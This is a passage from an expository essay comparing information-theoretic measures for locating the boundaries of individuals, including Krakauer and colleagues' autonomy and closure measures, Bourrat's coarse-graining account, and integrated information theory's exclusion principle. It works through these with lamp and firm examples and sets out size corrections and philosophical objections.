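| It keeps its present state | Unique to the lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It copies the second lamp | Unique to the surroundings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It keeps its present state, which always matches the second lamp's | Shared | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It turns on if exactly one of the two lamps is on | Complementary | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The rule in the last row is the *exclusive-or* function from logic. If an observer sees only the first lamp, its next state is equally likely to be on or off, because it also depends on the second lamp, so $A^*$ is zero. An observer who already knows the state of the second lamp can work out the first lamp's next state exactly after seeing the first lamp, so $A$ is 1 bit. The same reasoning with the lamps exchanged makes $nC$ 1 bit.

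The finer division has four unknown terms, but its equations relate them to only three independent quantities that an analyst can calculate from the record, so one term needs a separate definition. Ingel and colleagues note that researchers have proposed many definitions and agreed on none. Krakauer and colleagues use the division to guide intuition, and $A^*$, $A$ and $nC$ don't depend on it.

In the journal version, each of these three quantities measures a form of individuality. $A^*$ measures *organismal* individuality, because an organism shares information with its environment through adaptation or learning and also holds private information that it needs to function. $A$ measures *colonial* individuality, as in microbes and similar aggregates, which share little information with their environment and regulate themselves through continual interaction with it. $nC$ measures *environmentally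 determined* individuality, as in a vortex that forms because of temperature differences in a fluid.

The 2014 preprint used different labels. It linked colonies to a high $A^* - A$, on the grounds that a colony and its environment have complex synergistic relationships. But synergy lowers that difference, as the exclusive-or lamp shows, so the later choice of $A$ fits the formula better. The meaning of $nC$ changed even more. The preprint treated a high value as a sign that the analyst had chosen the wrong unit and was looking at a collection of poorly integrated components, whereas in the journal version it can indicate a kind of individual. The exclusive-or lamp would count as both colonial and environmentally determined, and we can't tell from the numbers alone whether it is an individual or a badly drawn boundary.

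### A system of two units

Krakauer and colleagues illustrate the measures with one unit as the system and one as the environment. Each has the state +1 or −1. The probability that the system's next state is $s'$ is

$$p(s'\mid s,e) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2s'(\delta+\alpha s+\beta e+\gamma se)}}$$

where $s$ and $e$ in the sum $\delta+\alpha s+\beta e+\gamma se$ are the present states of the system and the environment. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly the system follows its own past, and $\beta$ how strongly it follows the environment. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the influence of the two in combination, which works like the exclusive-or rule, and $\delta$ is a constant bias. The environment obeys a similar formula. In one version it is random, and in the other it has memory, with its own $\alpha$ at 2 and its other couplings at zero.

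With no bias, the formula gives these values in bits:

| Environment | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Random | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Random | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| With memory | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.17 |

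The authors vary all three parameters and report that, when $\gamma$ is zero, organismal and colonial individuality are both easiest to detect at high $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where the two kinds look the same. In a random environment, this holds only if $\alpha$ is well above $\beta$. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, the system's possible next states are equally likely whenever its current state differs from the environment's, and both measures of individuality fall.

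As $\gamma$ rises, the two forms separate. Colonial individuality becomes clearest at low $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where prediction depends on knowing both units. Organismal individuality weakens and persists only if $\alpha$ is high. For example, with $\gamma$ at 2, increasing $\alpha$ from 2 to 4 raises $A^*$ from 0.19 to 0.93 bits. At high $\gamma$, environmental determination becomes almost indistinguishable from colonial individuality.

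The environment with memory gives the most awkward result. The system in the last row has no memory and only copies the environment, with a little noise. Its $A^*$ is zero in a random environment but 0.70 bits here, because this environment rarely changes, so the system's present state is a good guide to what it will copy next. Krakauer and colleagues interpret this as adaptation, in which the system has internalized information that used to flow in from outside. But a thermometer in a room that warms slowly would have a high $A^*$ for the same reason, and few people would call it an organism. $A$ is zero for this system, which seems more reasonable, and Ingel and colleagues also recommend using $A$ when the environment drives the agent.

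### Enlarging the system until prediction stops improving

These measures all apply to a boundary that someone has already drawn, but the preprint also proposes a way to find one. An analyst starts with some variables as the system, adds others from the surroundings, and checks whether autonomy increases. If it doesn't, the added variables were unnecessary. The individual is "the largest set of processes" that the analyst reaches before additions stop improving the prediction.

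The analyst can also follow $nC$. If $\Delta S$ stands for the variables that move into the system and $E'$ for the surroundings that remain, the new value is

$$nC' = nC - I(\Delta S_n;S_{n+1}|S_n) + I(E'_n;\Delta S_{n+1}|S_n,S_{n+1},\Delta S_n)$$

The subtracted term is the influence on the old system that used to come from outside and is now internal. The added term is the influence of the remaining surroundings on the new members. The system becomes more closed if the subtracted term is larger than the added one. Krakauer and colleagues treat a rise in autonomy together with a fall in $nC$ as evidence that the enlargement has captured more of the individual.

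In the three-lamp example from the start, lamp X alone has an $A^*$ of 0 and an $nC$ of 1 bit. Adding Y, which swaps states with X, raises $A^*$ to 2 bits and lowers $nC$ to 0. Adding the coin-toss lamp Z changes neither value, so the procedure stops at X and Y. In the preprint's own example, predictions of an animal's future improve if the system includes its metabolism and behaviour as well as its motor system, but including a second animal's limbs is unlikely to improve them. If no grouping does better than any other, the preprint concludes that the data contain no individuals.

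The journal version keeps the enlargement test but no longer presents it as enough to find a boundary. Krakauer and colleagues had already noted in 2014 that neither $A^*$ nor $A$ can fall as the system grows. They now conclude from this that the measures "are not sufficient to detect the precise boundaries between individuals" without an added penalty for size, which they don't specify. They also drop the sentence about the largest set of processes. They say they aim to offer several informational "windows" on individuality, and they leave the search for an optimal division to future work.

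The two versions therefore maximize different things. The 2014 preprint's procedure increases autonomy step by step and stops when there are no further gains, so it can end without comparing every candidate. The preprint works through the enlargement for both $A^*$ and $A$ but doesn't specify which to use if they give different results. The 2020 version recommends maximizing $A^*$ to find organisms and, separately, maximizing $A$ to find colonies, which may give different boundaries. Neither version maximizes $nC$.

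Both versions also leave open which variables to measure and how long a time step should be. The regularities that define an individual may not appear if the steps are very short or very long. *The information theory of individuality* suggests that the analysis itself will show which choices work best.

### Observed behaviour and interventions

Krakauer and colleagues use only the states that occurred, so the boundary they find can depend on the starting conditions. Suppose lamps X and Y, which still swap states, both start on in half the recorded runs and both start off in the rest. Because the swapped states are identical, neither lamp ever changes. X alone appears to be a perfect individual, with an $A^*$ of 1 bit and an $nC$ of 0. The pair also has an $A^*$ of 1 bit, so the enlargement procedure stops at X. But if both lamps were on and an experimenter turned Y off by hand, X would go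 off at the next step. Integrated information theory includes such interventions and still selects the pair.

Krakauer and colleagues accept part of this limitation. They note that a system can be closed without being causally independent of its environment, as long as its own state already predicts the environment's influence. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* makes the more general objection that the boundary between a system and its environment is difficult to infer from correlations over time, because they don't show what each contributes.

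Albantakis compared the two approaches on simulated agents with evolved neural networks of up to four internal units. The agents had to follow a path marked with symbols for left and right turns. The symbols had fixed meanings in the easiest of three conditions. In the other two, their meanings changed at random between trials, so a successful agent would normally have to learn and remember them. Across 150 evolutionary runs, 97 of the final agents completed every path.

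Albantakis calculated $A$ from the recorded behaviour of these agents, using their sensor inputs over four steps in place of the environment. $A$ was close to zero in the easy condition and about 1 bit in the other two, and it varied little between agents on the same task. A version calculated from interventions varied considerably between agents that did the same task equally well. The observed measure mostly reflected what the task required, while the interventional one also reflected each network's structure.

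The extra bit is probably the agent's memory of what a symbol means. Albantakis suggests that it might disappear if the calculation included more of the sensor history, because the agent first got the information from outside. Whether such a memory counts as autonomy would then depend on how far back the analyst looks. $A^*$ includes this memory, but in these deterministic agents $A^*$ was almost perfectly correlated with entropy ($\rho = 0.99$), so it measured little beyond how varied an agent's states were.

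Albantakis also found no clear correlation between the closure measures and $\Phi$, calculated with the 2014 version of integrated information theory. One reason to expect a difference is that the closure measures don't test whether a set can be cut into parts without losing information, as $\Phi$ does. Two unconnected pairs of swapping lamps together have an $A^*$ of 4 bits and an $nC$ of 0, which makes the set of four look like a better individual than either pair, but its $\Phi$ is zero. The enlargement procedure avoids the set of four only if the analyst adds lamps one at a time, because adding one lamp from the second pair to the first doesn't raise $A^*$, while adding both at once doubles it.

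Interventions require the full table of transition probabilities, which biologists rarely have, though they can sometimes use a model instead. Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, applied integrated information theory to a network of on-off units that models the cell cycle of fission yeast, and argued that stable causal borders could help distinguish living from non-living systems. Borders found this way apply to the yeast itself only as far as the model is accurate.

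Krakauer and colleagues also compare a fixed set of variables from one step to the next. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) removes this restriction by following individuals whose contents change, divide or merge over time.

### Bourrat's response: individuals as useful summaries

The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat takes up the idea that an individual is something that supports good predictions. According to Bourrat, Krakauer and colleagues consider only how accurate the predictions are. He prefers to follow Libby and colleagues, who also consider how much measurement and computation the predictions require. In their example, two species of fungi and two species of algae can combine into lichens, and an investigator with limited computing power may do better to track lichens than to track every fungus and alga.

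Bourrat's account relies on *coarse-graining*, which means discarding detail, as when someone rounds a measurement. In his main example, a population of single cells moves in various directions, and he asks whether groups of three are better described as multicellular organisms. If three neighbours are heading at 240, 220 and 200 degrees, their average of 220 is within 20 degrees of each heading. If they are heading at 350, 240 and 80 degrees, the average is about 223 and the largest error is 143. Replacing the three cells with one larger entity therefore loses much more detail in the second group than in the first, where the loss is small.

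To test a grouping, an investigator predicts the same later state in two ways. For the "truthful" prediction, $C_T$, the investigator follows every cell forward in time and then averages the cells into groups. For the "projected" prediction, $C_P$, the investigator averages first and then follows only the groups. The error is $\delta_C = C_T - C_P$, and the grouping is acceptable if the error stays below a threshold $\theta$, which depends on the investigator's purpose. The acceptable grouping with the smallest error is the best candidate for a level of individuality.

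One trait isn't enough for this test. Cells near the same patch of food will drift towards it together and look like parts of one organism, though each is responding to the food separately. If the investigator then shines a light that they avoid, they may scatter. Bourrat therefore asks for a grouping that predicts many traits, and suggests checking that its error stays low across different states of the environment.

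Minimizing error alone can't determine the size of an individual, because it always favours the smallest units: following every cell separately produces no error. $A^*$, by contrast, never penalizes adding variables. In Bourrat's account, limited resources favour larger units. Suppose a computer can perform 100 operations and needs one per entity per time step. It can follow ten cells for 10 steps, or two groups of cells for 50. Beyond the tenth step, only the rougher prediction, made from the groups, is available.

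Bourrat uses this to explain how new levels of individuality appear in evolution. Early in the transition from single cells to multicellular organisms, biologists can measure a group's reproductive success by the number of cells it produces. Later they count new groups instead, and the two measures can rank groups differently. A group that produces eight cells may form only two new groups, while one that produces six may form three. On Bourrat's view, biologists have to describe selection in terms of groups because tracking the cells has become too difficult or impossible, not because selection has in fact moved to a new level.

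Bourrat gives such individuals a "quasi-ontological" status. They are summaries of what their parts do, but biologists are justified in treating them as real when they can't otherwise make the predictions they need. Krakauer and colleagues hoped to find out whether ant colonies and viruses are individuals in a deeper physical sense or only because of how people perceive them. For Bourrat, the answer depends partly on the observer's resources, so an easier way to measure and simulate every ant could weaken the case for treating the colony as an individual.

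## Why scores grow with size, and the corrections

In Bourrat's account, an observer's limited resources affect how large an individual can be. A rule that only maximizes $A^*$ has no such constraint, because adding variables to a candidate never lowers its score. If the whole world is one of the candidates, no other candidate can score higher.

In their 2014 preprint, Krakauer and colleagues write of their two autonomy measures that "they can never decrease" as a system grows. The proof for $A^*$ needs only the *chain rule* for mutual information, which splits what two variables $U$ and $V$ reveal about a third:

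$$I(U,V;W) = I(U;W) + I(V;W\mid U)$$

Let $S$ be the old candidate and $\Delta S$ the added variables. Applying the rule to the present states and then to the next states gives

$$\begin{aligned} I(S_n,\Delta S_n;\,S_{n+1},\Delta S_{n+1}) &= I(S_n;\,S_{n+1},\Delta S_{n+1}) + I(\Delta S_n;\,S_{n+1},\Delta S_{n+1}\mid S_n) \\ &= \underbrace{I(S_n;S_{n+1})}_{\text{old } A^*} + I(S_n;\Delta S_{n+1}\mid S_{n+1}) + I(\Delta S_n;\,S_{n+1},\Delta S_{n+1}\mid S_n) \end{aligned}$$

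Mutual information, conditional or not, is never negative, so the new score is at least as high as the old one. It stays the same only if both extra terms are zero, meaning that the added variables don't help to predict the enlarged candidate and the old candidate doesn't help to predict the future of the added variables.

Leaving the whole world out of the family doesn't solve the problem, because some candidate that lacks just one variable then has the highest score. Informational closure doesn't help either, because the whole world has no surroundings and so its $nC$ is zero, the lowest possible value. Maximum entropy goal-directedness can grow in a similar way.

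The proof also covers scores estimated from a recording, if the analyst treats the observed frequencies as probabilities. Chance patterns in a short recording usually make the extra terms slightly positive. Adding an irrelevant variable then raises the score slightly, and the whole world scores higher than any smaller set of variables.

### An example with four lamps

At every step, lamps 1 and 2 swap states, a fresh coin toss sets lamp 3, and lamp 4 keeps its state. Each lamp starts on or off with equal probability, independently of the others. The example is invented, and its values are calculated directly from the definitions.

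| Candidate | $A^*$ (bits) | $A^*$ per lamp | $A^*$ minus the parts' own $A^*$, weakest cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 0 | no score |
| {4} | 1 | 1 | no score |
| {1,2} | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| {1,2,3} | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| {1,2,4} | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |

The other nine candidates have an $A^*$ of 0 or 1 bit and do no better than these in the other columns. A sensible rule would pick lamps 1 and 2 as one system and perhaps lamp 4 as another. $A^*$ instead gives its highest score to the set of all four lamps and to {1,2,4}, because the scores of independent sets add.

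The preprint's enlargement procedure has the same difficulty. If an analyst starts with lamp 1, adding lamp 2 raises the score and so does adding lamp 4. Krakauer and colleagues also look for a fall in $nC$, which would keep lamp 4 out of {1,2}, because that pair is already closed. But if the analyst starts with lamps 1 and 4, adding lamp 2 raises $A^*$ from 1 bit to 3 and lowers $nC$ from 1 bit to 0. Both changes favour the enlargement, so the result is {1,2,4}.

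### Charging for size

Krakauer and colleagues leave open which size penalty to use. A simple choice is to divide the score by the number of variables, and studies of simulated ecosystems have used size-normalized scores. For the four lamps, dividing makes {1,2}, {4} and {1,2,4} tie at 1 bit per lamp.

Dividing a system's score by its number of members assumes that the average matters more than the total. Merging two independent systems gives a weighted average of their scores, so the merged set can't score higher than the better of the two. However, the average doesn't show whether the members of a set belong together. If lamp 4 keeps its state only 90 per cent of the time, its score drops to 0.53 bits and the pair of lamps 1 and 2 scores higher. If lamp 4 is perfect but lamps 1 and 2 each copy the other correctly only 90 per cent of the time, the pair drops to 0.53 bits per lamp and lamp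 4 scores higher. In both cases lamps 1 and 2 depend on each other and lamp 4 depends on neither.

Dividing by the number of lamps also favors simple memory. A lamp has only two states, so no set of lamps can average more than 1 bit per lamp. A single lamp that keeps its state reaches this limit, so a larger system can at best tie with it, however complex it is.

Other penalties give other answers. In the table, $|S|$ is the number of lamps in a candidate.

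| Corrected score | Winner | Winning value |
|---|---|---|
| $A^*/\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert}$ | {1,2,4} | 1.73 |
| $A^*/\lvert S\rvert$ | tie: {1,2}, {4}, {1,2,4} | 1 |
| $A^*/\lvert S\rvert^2$ | {4} | 1 |
| $A^* - 0.5\,\lvert S\rvert$ | {1,2,4} | 1.5 |
| $A^* - 1.5\,\lvert S\rvert$ | {4} | −0.5 |
| $A^* - 0.25\,\lvert S\rvert^2$ | {1,2} | 1 |

With a fixed penalty per lamp, the pair never wins outright. A penalty below 1 bit selects {1,2,4}, a penalty above 1 bit selects {4}, and at exactly 1 bit all three tie. A penalty that grows with the square of the size selects the pair only if its coefficient is between one fifth and one third. The lamps' behaviour gives no reason to prefer one of these penalties over another, so an analyst who wants the pair could choose a formula that selects it.

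The result also depends on how the analyst lists the variables. If they record lamps 1 and 2 as a single variable with four possible states, the pair has 2 bits per variable and gets the highest score under plain division, even though the lamps behave exactly as before.

### Keeping the smallest set that reaches the maximum

Taking the smallest set that reaches the highest $A^*$ avoids the need to choose a penalty. In the four-lamp example, this rule removes the coin toss and returns {1,2,4}.

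The rule counts anything that adds to the total as part of the system. This works if the world contains one system and some noise. If there are several independent systems, each adds its own bits, so the rule combines them all. On a planet with many separate organisms, it would return all of them as one system.

It is also sensitive to very weak regularities. If lamp 3 repeated its previous state 51 times in 100, the extra 0.0003 bits would make the set of all four lamps the only maximizer.

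### Subtracting what the parts predict alone

Another correction asks how much better a candidate predicts its future as a whole than its parts do separately. For a cut that divides $S$ into parts $M^1,\dots,M^r$, the *whole-minus-sum* score is

$$\varphi(S) = I(S_n;S_{n+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{r} I(M^k_n;M^k_{n+1})$$

The rule evaluates this formula at the candidate's weakest cut. The formula comes from IIT 2.0, and *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (2015) gives it in this form. *On a Model for Integrated Information* proves that a system made of independent parts scores zero.

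Cutting between lamps 1 and 2 loses both bits, since neither lamp predicts its own next state. Cutting lamp 4 off from the pair loses nothing, because the pair still predicts 2 bits and lamp 4 still predicts 1. The set {1,2,4} therefore scores zero, and {1,2} is the only candidate with a positive score.

This correction needs no penalty for size, but it assumes that independence between parts counts against a candidate. It also doesn't determine the right way to score a single variable, which has no parts to subtract. The table gives lamp 4 no score. If the rule instead credited a single variable with all of its self-prediction, as the newer revision of IIT does with intrinsic information, lamp 4 would have 1 bit and could count as a second system.

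Size also affects the choice of cut, because an uncorrected search would again favour lopsided cuts. To correct for this, IIT 2.0 divides the loss by the product of the smallest part's entropy and one less than the number of parts. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, warn that such factors can make the result unstable when connection strengths change slightly, and can magnify numerical errors.

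To avoid these factors, the 2018 comparison uses only cuts into equal halves. This is reasonable for comparing measures on a fixed network, but it could give misleading results in a search for boundaries. Suppose three lamps form a ring in which each copies the one before, and a fourth lamp keeps its own state. Every cut into equal halves goes through the ring and loses 2 bits, so the set of four scores 2 bits. The fourth lamp has no connection to the rest, but only a cut separating it from the other three would show this.

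A positive score can also reflect different kinds of organization. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, describe three systems of two on-off units that all score 1 bit. In the first, one unit copies the other but does not influence it. In the second, one unit's next state is the exclusive-or of both present states, while the other unit is random. In the third, both units are random except that the pair keeps the same parity, so an even number of "on" units stays even and an odd number stays odd.

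The copying system causes the most trouble for choosing boundaries, because it scores as an integrated pair even though the influence runs only one way. IIT 4.0's one-way cuts would give both this system and the exclusive-or system a score of zero. IIT 4.0 does not apply to the parity system, because the theory requires the units' next states to be independent given their present states.

### When the parts hold the same information

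The whole-minus-sum score can be negative. Suppose two lamps always match and both keep their state. Together, their current states give 1 bit of information about their future states, because seeing one lamp reveals the other. Each lamp's state alone also gives 1 bit about its own future, so the score is $1 - (1+1) = -1$ bit. Two unrelated coin tosses score zero and would rank above the lamps.

The cause is *redundancy*, or shared information, which the whole contains once but the formula subtracts once for each part. Mediano and colleagues show this by classifying information by which parts hold it at one step and which hold it at the next, which gives 16 categories for two parts. The score adds the information that moves between the parts and the information that depends on both together, and subtracts the information that both parts hold at both steps. *Integrated information as a common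 signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) describes the measure as a balance between transfer and redundancy.

Parts that interact can therefore still have a low score, because redundancy between them can cancel out the interaction. This could be a serious problem in biology. The cells of one body carry nearly the same genome, so each cell preserves much of the same genetic information. The formula would subtract this shared information and lower the body's score.

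The 2018 comparison includes a model of two continuous units, each of which responds equally to the present states of both and receives random noise. With a connection strength of 0.4, the score calculated from the model's equations is about 0.12 bits when the units receive independent noise. The score falls to zero when the correlation between the noise inputs is about 0.15, and approaches −0.74 bits as the inputs become identical. The connections and the total information carried from one step to the next stay the same throughout.

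One remedy is to add back the doubly subtracted redundancy. In their 2021 paper, Mediano and colleagues call the result $\Phi^R$ and show that it stays positive in the two-unit model, approaching zero as the noise becomes fully correlated. They also test it on a simulated human brain by gradually strengthening the connections between regions. At the strength where the simulation best fits data from awake people, the average whole-minus-sum score for pairs of regions drops sharply and is often below zero, while $\Phi^R$ peaks, so the simulated brain appears least integrated by the first measure and most integrated by the second.

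$\Phi^R$ depends on how shared information is defined, which is disputed. The simulation results in the 2021 paper hold under two definitions, but those definitions may give different results in other systems.

Another remedy, called *integrated stochastic interaction*, measures how much the cut increases uncertainty instead of how much information it loses. This adds the correlation between the parts' present states to the original score:

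$$\tilde{\varphi} = \varphi + I(M^1_n;\dots;M^r_n)$$

The result is never negative, and the two matching lamps now score zero. But if one new coin toss at each step sets both lamps, the pair scores 1 bit even though neither lamp affects the other. A rule based on this measure could group two plants that merely respond to the same weather. In the two-unit model, the score grows without limit as the noise inputs become identical.

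These are only a few of the possible comparisons between a whole and its parts. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, counts five ways of separating the parts, twelve choices of probability distributions to compare and seven ways of comparing them, or 420 combinations. Requiring certain attractive properties reduces these to a handful, but someone still has to choose which properties to require.

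In the 2018 comparison, no two of the six measures agreed consistently across all the analyses. A single measure's ranking of networks can also change with their overall connection strength. Among six eight-unit networks scaled to the same strength, the whole-minus-sum score was highest for a one-way ring. At a lower strength, it was highest for two networks that earlier researchers had designed to maximize it.

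Negative scores come from using observed states. IIT 2.0, like IIT 4.0, gives every possible state equal weight, so the parts start out independent. The whole-minus-sum score then equals integrated stochastic interaction, which can't be negative. If an experimenter sets the two matching lamps independently, they carry 2 bits together and 1 bit each, and the score is zero. Mediano and colleagues use observed states because continuous variables generally have no unique equivalent of "every state equally likely", and because researchers can then apply the measures to real recordings.

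### Does $\varphi_s$ escape the problem?

$\varphi_s$ also relies on interventions, and different parts of its formula handle noise and unrelated systems. The values below come from applying the definitions in Albantakis and colleagues to the four lamps and counting all of lamp 4's intrinsic information as integrated.

| Candidate | Intrinsic information (ibits) | $\varphi_s$ (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
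| {4} | 1 | 1 |
| {1,2} | 2 | 2 |
| {1,2,4} | 3 | 0 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 1.5 | 0 |

The coin toss halves the intrinsic information, as in the three-lamp example. Albantakis and colleagues call this *dilution* and contrast it with *expansion*, the gain from specifying the states of more units. Only the cut separates the pair from lamp 4, by reducing the score of {1,2,4} to zero. Dilution doesn't, because lamp 4 is just as predictable as the pair. With the cut, the rule finds the pair first and lamp 4 second.

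$\varphi_s$ is therefore not monotone, so the whole world doesn't automatically score highest. The score can still depend strongly on size. The noisy ring of six units from IIT 4.0 scores about 1.75 ibits. By the same formula, a ring of 20 units would score about 1.35 and a ring of 100 about 0.32. The minimum cut always severs two equally strong links, but the chance that every unit copies correctly falls as the ring grows, which lowers the score.

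Other networks show the opposite trend. Suppose $n$ lamps are all on, and each turns on only if all $n$ were on at the previous step. Cutting a lamp's inputs from $m$ others loses $m$ bits, the largest loss possible under the theorem in *System Integrated Information*. Every cut therefore has the same corrected value, and the tie goes to the cut with the largest uncorrected loss, which isolates every lamp. The resulting score is $n(n-1)$, or 2 ibits for two lamps, 6 for three and 12 for four. If some of the lamps are held on as background, the rest follow the same rule, so every lamp added to a candidate raises its score. That growth seems reasonable because each lamp depends on all the others.

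Unlike the size penalties for $A^*$, dilution has no adjustable coefficient. Albantakis and colleagues argue that their formula for intrinsic information is the only one that satisfies three required properties, which they call causality, specificity and intrinsicality. The strength of this argument depends on how well those properties are justified. Without the selectivity factor, for example, every ring above would score about 1.95, whatever its size.

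## Candidates inside candidates, ties and sudden jumps

If adding variables to a candidate can lower its score, the score may have several local maxima. A living cell probably scores higher than the same cell plus a molecule drifting past, and a person probably scores higher than that person plus a stranger's hand. A company might also score higher than the same company without its accountants. If so, each of these sets scores higher than any set that differs from it slightly, even though the cell is part of the person and the person is part of the company. A rule that draws boundaries by maximizing the score must specify how to choose among these local maxima.

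### Four policies for one small firm

Suppose Ann and Ben run a firm, and an analyst models each of them as three cells. Counting the whole firm, six cells form 63 possible sets. The scores here are invented:

| Candidate | Number of such sets | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All three of Ann's cells | 1 | 5 |
| All three of Ben's cells | 1 | 4 |
| The whole firm | 1 | 3 |
| A single cell | 6 | 2 |
| Two cells of the same person | 6 | 1 |
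| Any other set | 48 | 0.5 |

The simplest policy is to keep only the highest-scoring candidate in the whole family, Ann. This rules out Ben as a system merely because Ann scores higher.

IIT instead searches recursively. The search keeps Ann, sets her cells aside, and finds Ben among the remaining cells. It excludes the firm and the single cells because each overlaps with Ann or Ben.

Another policy keeps every *local maximum*, meaning every set that scores higher than its neighbours. The analyst then has to say which sets are neighbours. One option is to count how many cells someone must add or remove to turn one set into the other:

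| Changes allowed between neighbours | Sets returned |
|---|---|
| 1 cell | The six single cells, Ann, Ben, the firm |
| Up to 2 cells | Ann, Ben, the firm |
| Up to 3, 4 or 5 cells | Ann, Ben |
| Up to 6 cells | Ann |

A single cell is ruled out once two changes are allowed, because adding two cells turns it into Ann or Ben. The firm is ruled out at three changes, because removing Ben's cells leaves Ann. At six changes every set is a neighbour of every other, so the policy is the same as keeping the global maximum. The scores don't determine which distance is right. The animats study's comparison with subsets and supersets doesn't use a distance, and here it selects Ann and Ben.

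The analyst can also keep the whole hierarchy and give each level a strength. The strength could be the score, which is 5 for Ann, 4 for Ben, 3 for the firm and 2 for each cell. It could also be the largest number of changes at which the set still wins, which is 1 for a cell, 2 for the firm, 5 for Ben and 6 for Ann. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets to place the boundary of a mind at perception and action. It holds that this boundary is nested, exists at several scales, and sometimes extends to objects in the environment. On this view, there can be more than one correct answer to where Ann's mind ends.

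### The case for a single winner

Supporters of IIT reject the hierarchy partly because an experience seems to belong to one definite subject. Tononi and colleagues ask the reader to imagine an experience that contains less or more than the present one. Whatever the reader imagines is again one whole experience with its own content, so they conclude that an indefinite experience is inconceivable.

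Another reason is that a full hierarchy would list several causes of the same movement. When Ann raises her hand, the causes would be Ann, her cells and perhaps the firm. Tononi and colleagues hold that only what exists can cause anything, and that only the winning set exists in its own right. They conclude that we cause our willed actions, and our neurons and atoms do not. Adding up all the scores in the example would similarly count the same cells more than once. The cells contribute 12, the two people 9 and the firm 3, which makes 24 from only six cells, while the recursive search counts 9.

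A defender of the hierarchy can answer that the levels aren't separate contributions. The weight of a bag of apples already includes the apples, so nobody adds their weight again. Avoiding double counting requires only a rule against adding across levels, which is weaker than the claim that just one level exists.

Exclusion also deals with near-copies. A brain without any one of its neurons is probably almost as integrated as the whole brain. If every set with a positive score had its own experience, each head would contain billions of nearly identical subjects. This seems to me the best reason for having some kind of competition.

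But this supports only a weaker rule than full exclusion. Keeping every local maximum also removes the near-copies, since each scores lower than the complete brain, and it doesn't require choosing between Ann and the firm.

### Three objections to exclusion

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects that under exclusion, a group could end its members' consciousness by becoming conscious itself. Suppose better communication raises the firm's score while Ann's and Ben's stay the same. At 4.5, the firm scores higher than Ben but lower than Ann. The search selects Ann first, which rules out the firm, so Ben is still selected. At 5.1, the firm scores higher than both and is selected instead, so Ann and Ben suddenly lose consciousness. Neither has changed much inside, and both may go on working, talking and saying they are conscious.

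A supporter of IIT can reply that conversation is a very weak link compared with the connections inside a brain. Cutting the link between two people would lose little, so the firm's $\varphi_s$ should stay far below each person's. This makes the case unlikely with present technology, but doesn't change what IIT implies for people with much stronger links. In some networks, larger sets also easily have higher $\varphi_s$ than the smaller sets inside them. With the lamps that turn on only if all were on before, connecting a third lamp to a pair creates a larger complex that excludes the pair.

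Supporters can also accept the conclusion. IIT already implies that two systems can behave identically while only one has a rich experience, so Ann's insistence that she is awake wouldn't prove that she is conscious. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes such changes as routine. On this reading, every piece of matter belongs to exactly one conscious system at any time, most of these systems have almost no experience, and their borders shift constantly as matter moves and interacts. That makes the theory consistent, but people who are confident that joining a group can't end their experience will still count the result against it.

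The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that exclusion conflicts with another of IIT's axioms, that experience is intrinsic, or exists for itself, because whether a set is a complex depends partly on what lies outside it. In the example, suppose the firm scores 4.5 and a small change in Ann's brain lowers her score to 4.4. The firm now has the highest score, and Ben loses consciousness because of the change in Ann's brain. An exact duplicate of Ben who worked alone would remain conscious.

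Barrett and colleagues reply that intrinsic existence means only that existence doesn't depend on an outside observer's point of view. On this reading, external matter can still affect whether an experience exists. Albantakis and colleagues give the reading some support, since they require the quality and quantity of existence to be independent of observers. But they also treat outside units as background that doesn't contribute directly to what a system is, which is hard to reconcile with letting those units determine whether the system is a complex.

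Even without exclusion, a candidate's score can still depend on its surroundings. Suppose lamps A and B swap states while lamp C is on, but B always goes off when C is off. The pair scores 2 ibits when C is on and 0 when C is off, before it is compared with any other candidate.

Tim Bayne, also a philosopher, doubts that exclusion follows from experience at all, because introspection happens within a single experience. Ann can notice what her experience contains, but she can't check whether her brain also supports a smaller experience of only the left half of the scene. The thought experiment in Tononi and colleagues shows at most that each experience is a whole, and several overlapping experiences could each be a whole.

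Barrett and colleagues largely concede this point. They call exclusion arguably the only axiom that isn't obvious from introspection, but still consider it a reasonable assumption. Exclusion then needs other support, such as the principle of maximal existence or successful predictions about where consciousness is located in the brain.

### Small changes and sudden jumps

Choosing a winner can also make the boundary unstable. Suppose eight units form two halves. The whole set scores 5.0, the left half 4.9 and the right half 3.0, and every other set scores less than 3.0. The recursive search returns the whole set as one system. Now suppose a slightly weaker link between the halves lowers the whole set's score to 4.8. The search now picks the left half first and then the right half, so the number of systems rises from one to two even though no score has changed by more than 0.2.

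The highest score in the family fell only from 5.0 to 4.9. If each score changes smoothly, so does the highest score, but the set with that score can change abruptly. In IIT, such a switch could also greatly change the experience. For example, a complex of eight units has 255 non-empty subsets that might contribute a distinction, while two complexes of four units have 15 each.

An abrupt change doesn't by itself refute the rule, since a drop of water also divides at some moment. But the drop visibly changes shape when it divides, whereas these eight units work almost exactly as before. In practice, an error of 0.1 in estimating either score could make the wrong candidate score highest, so a researcher who reports a boundary should also report the runner-up and its score.

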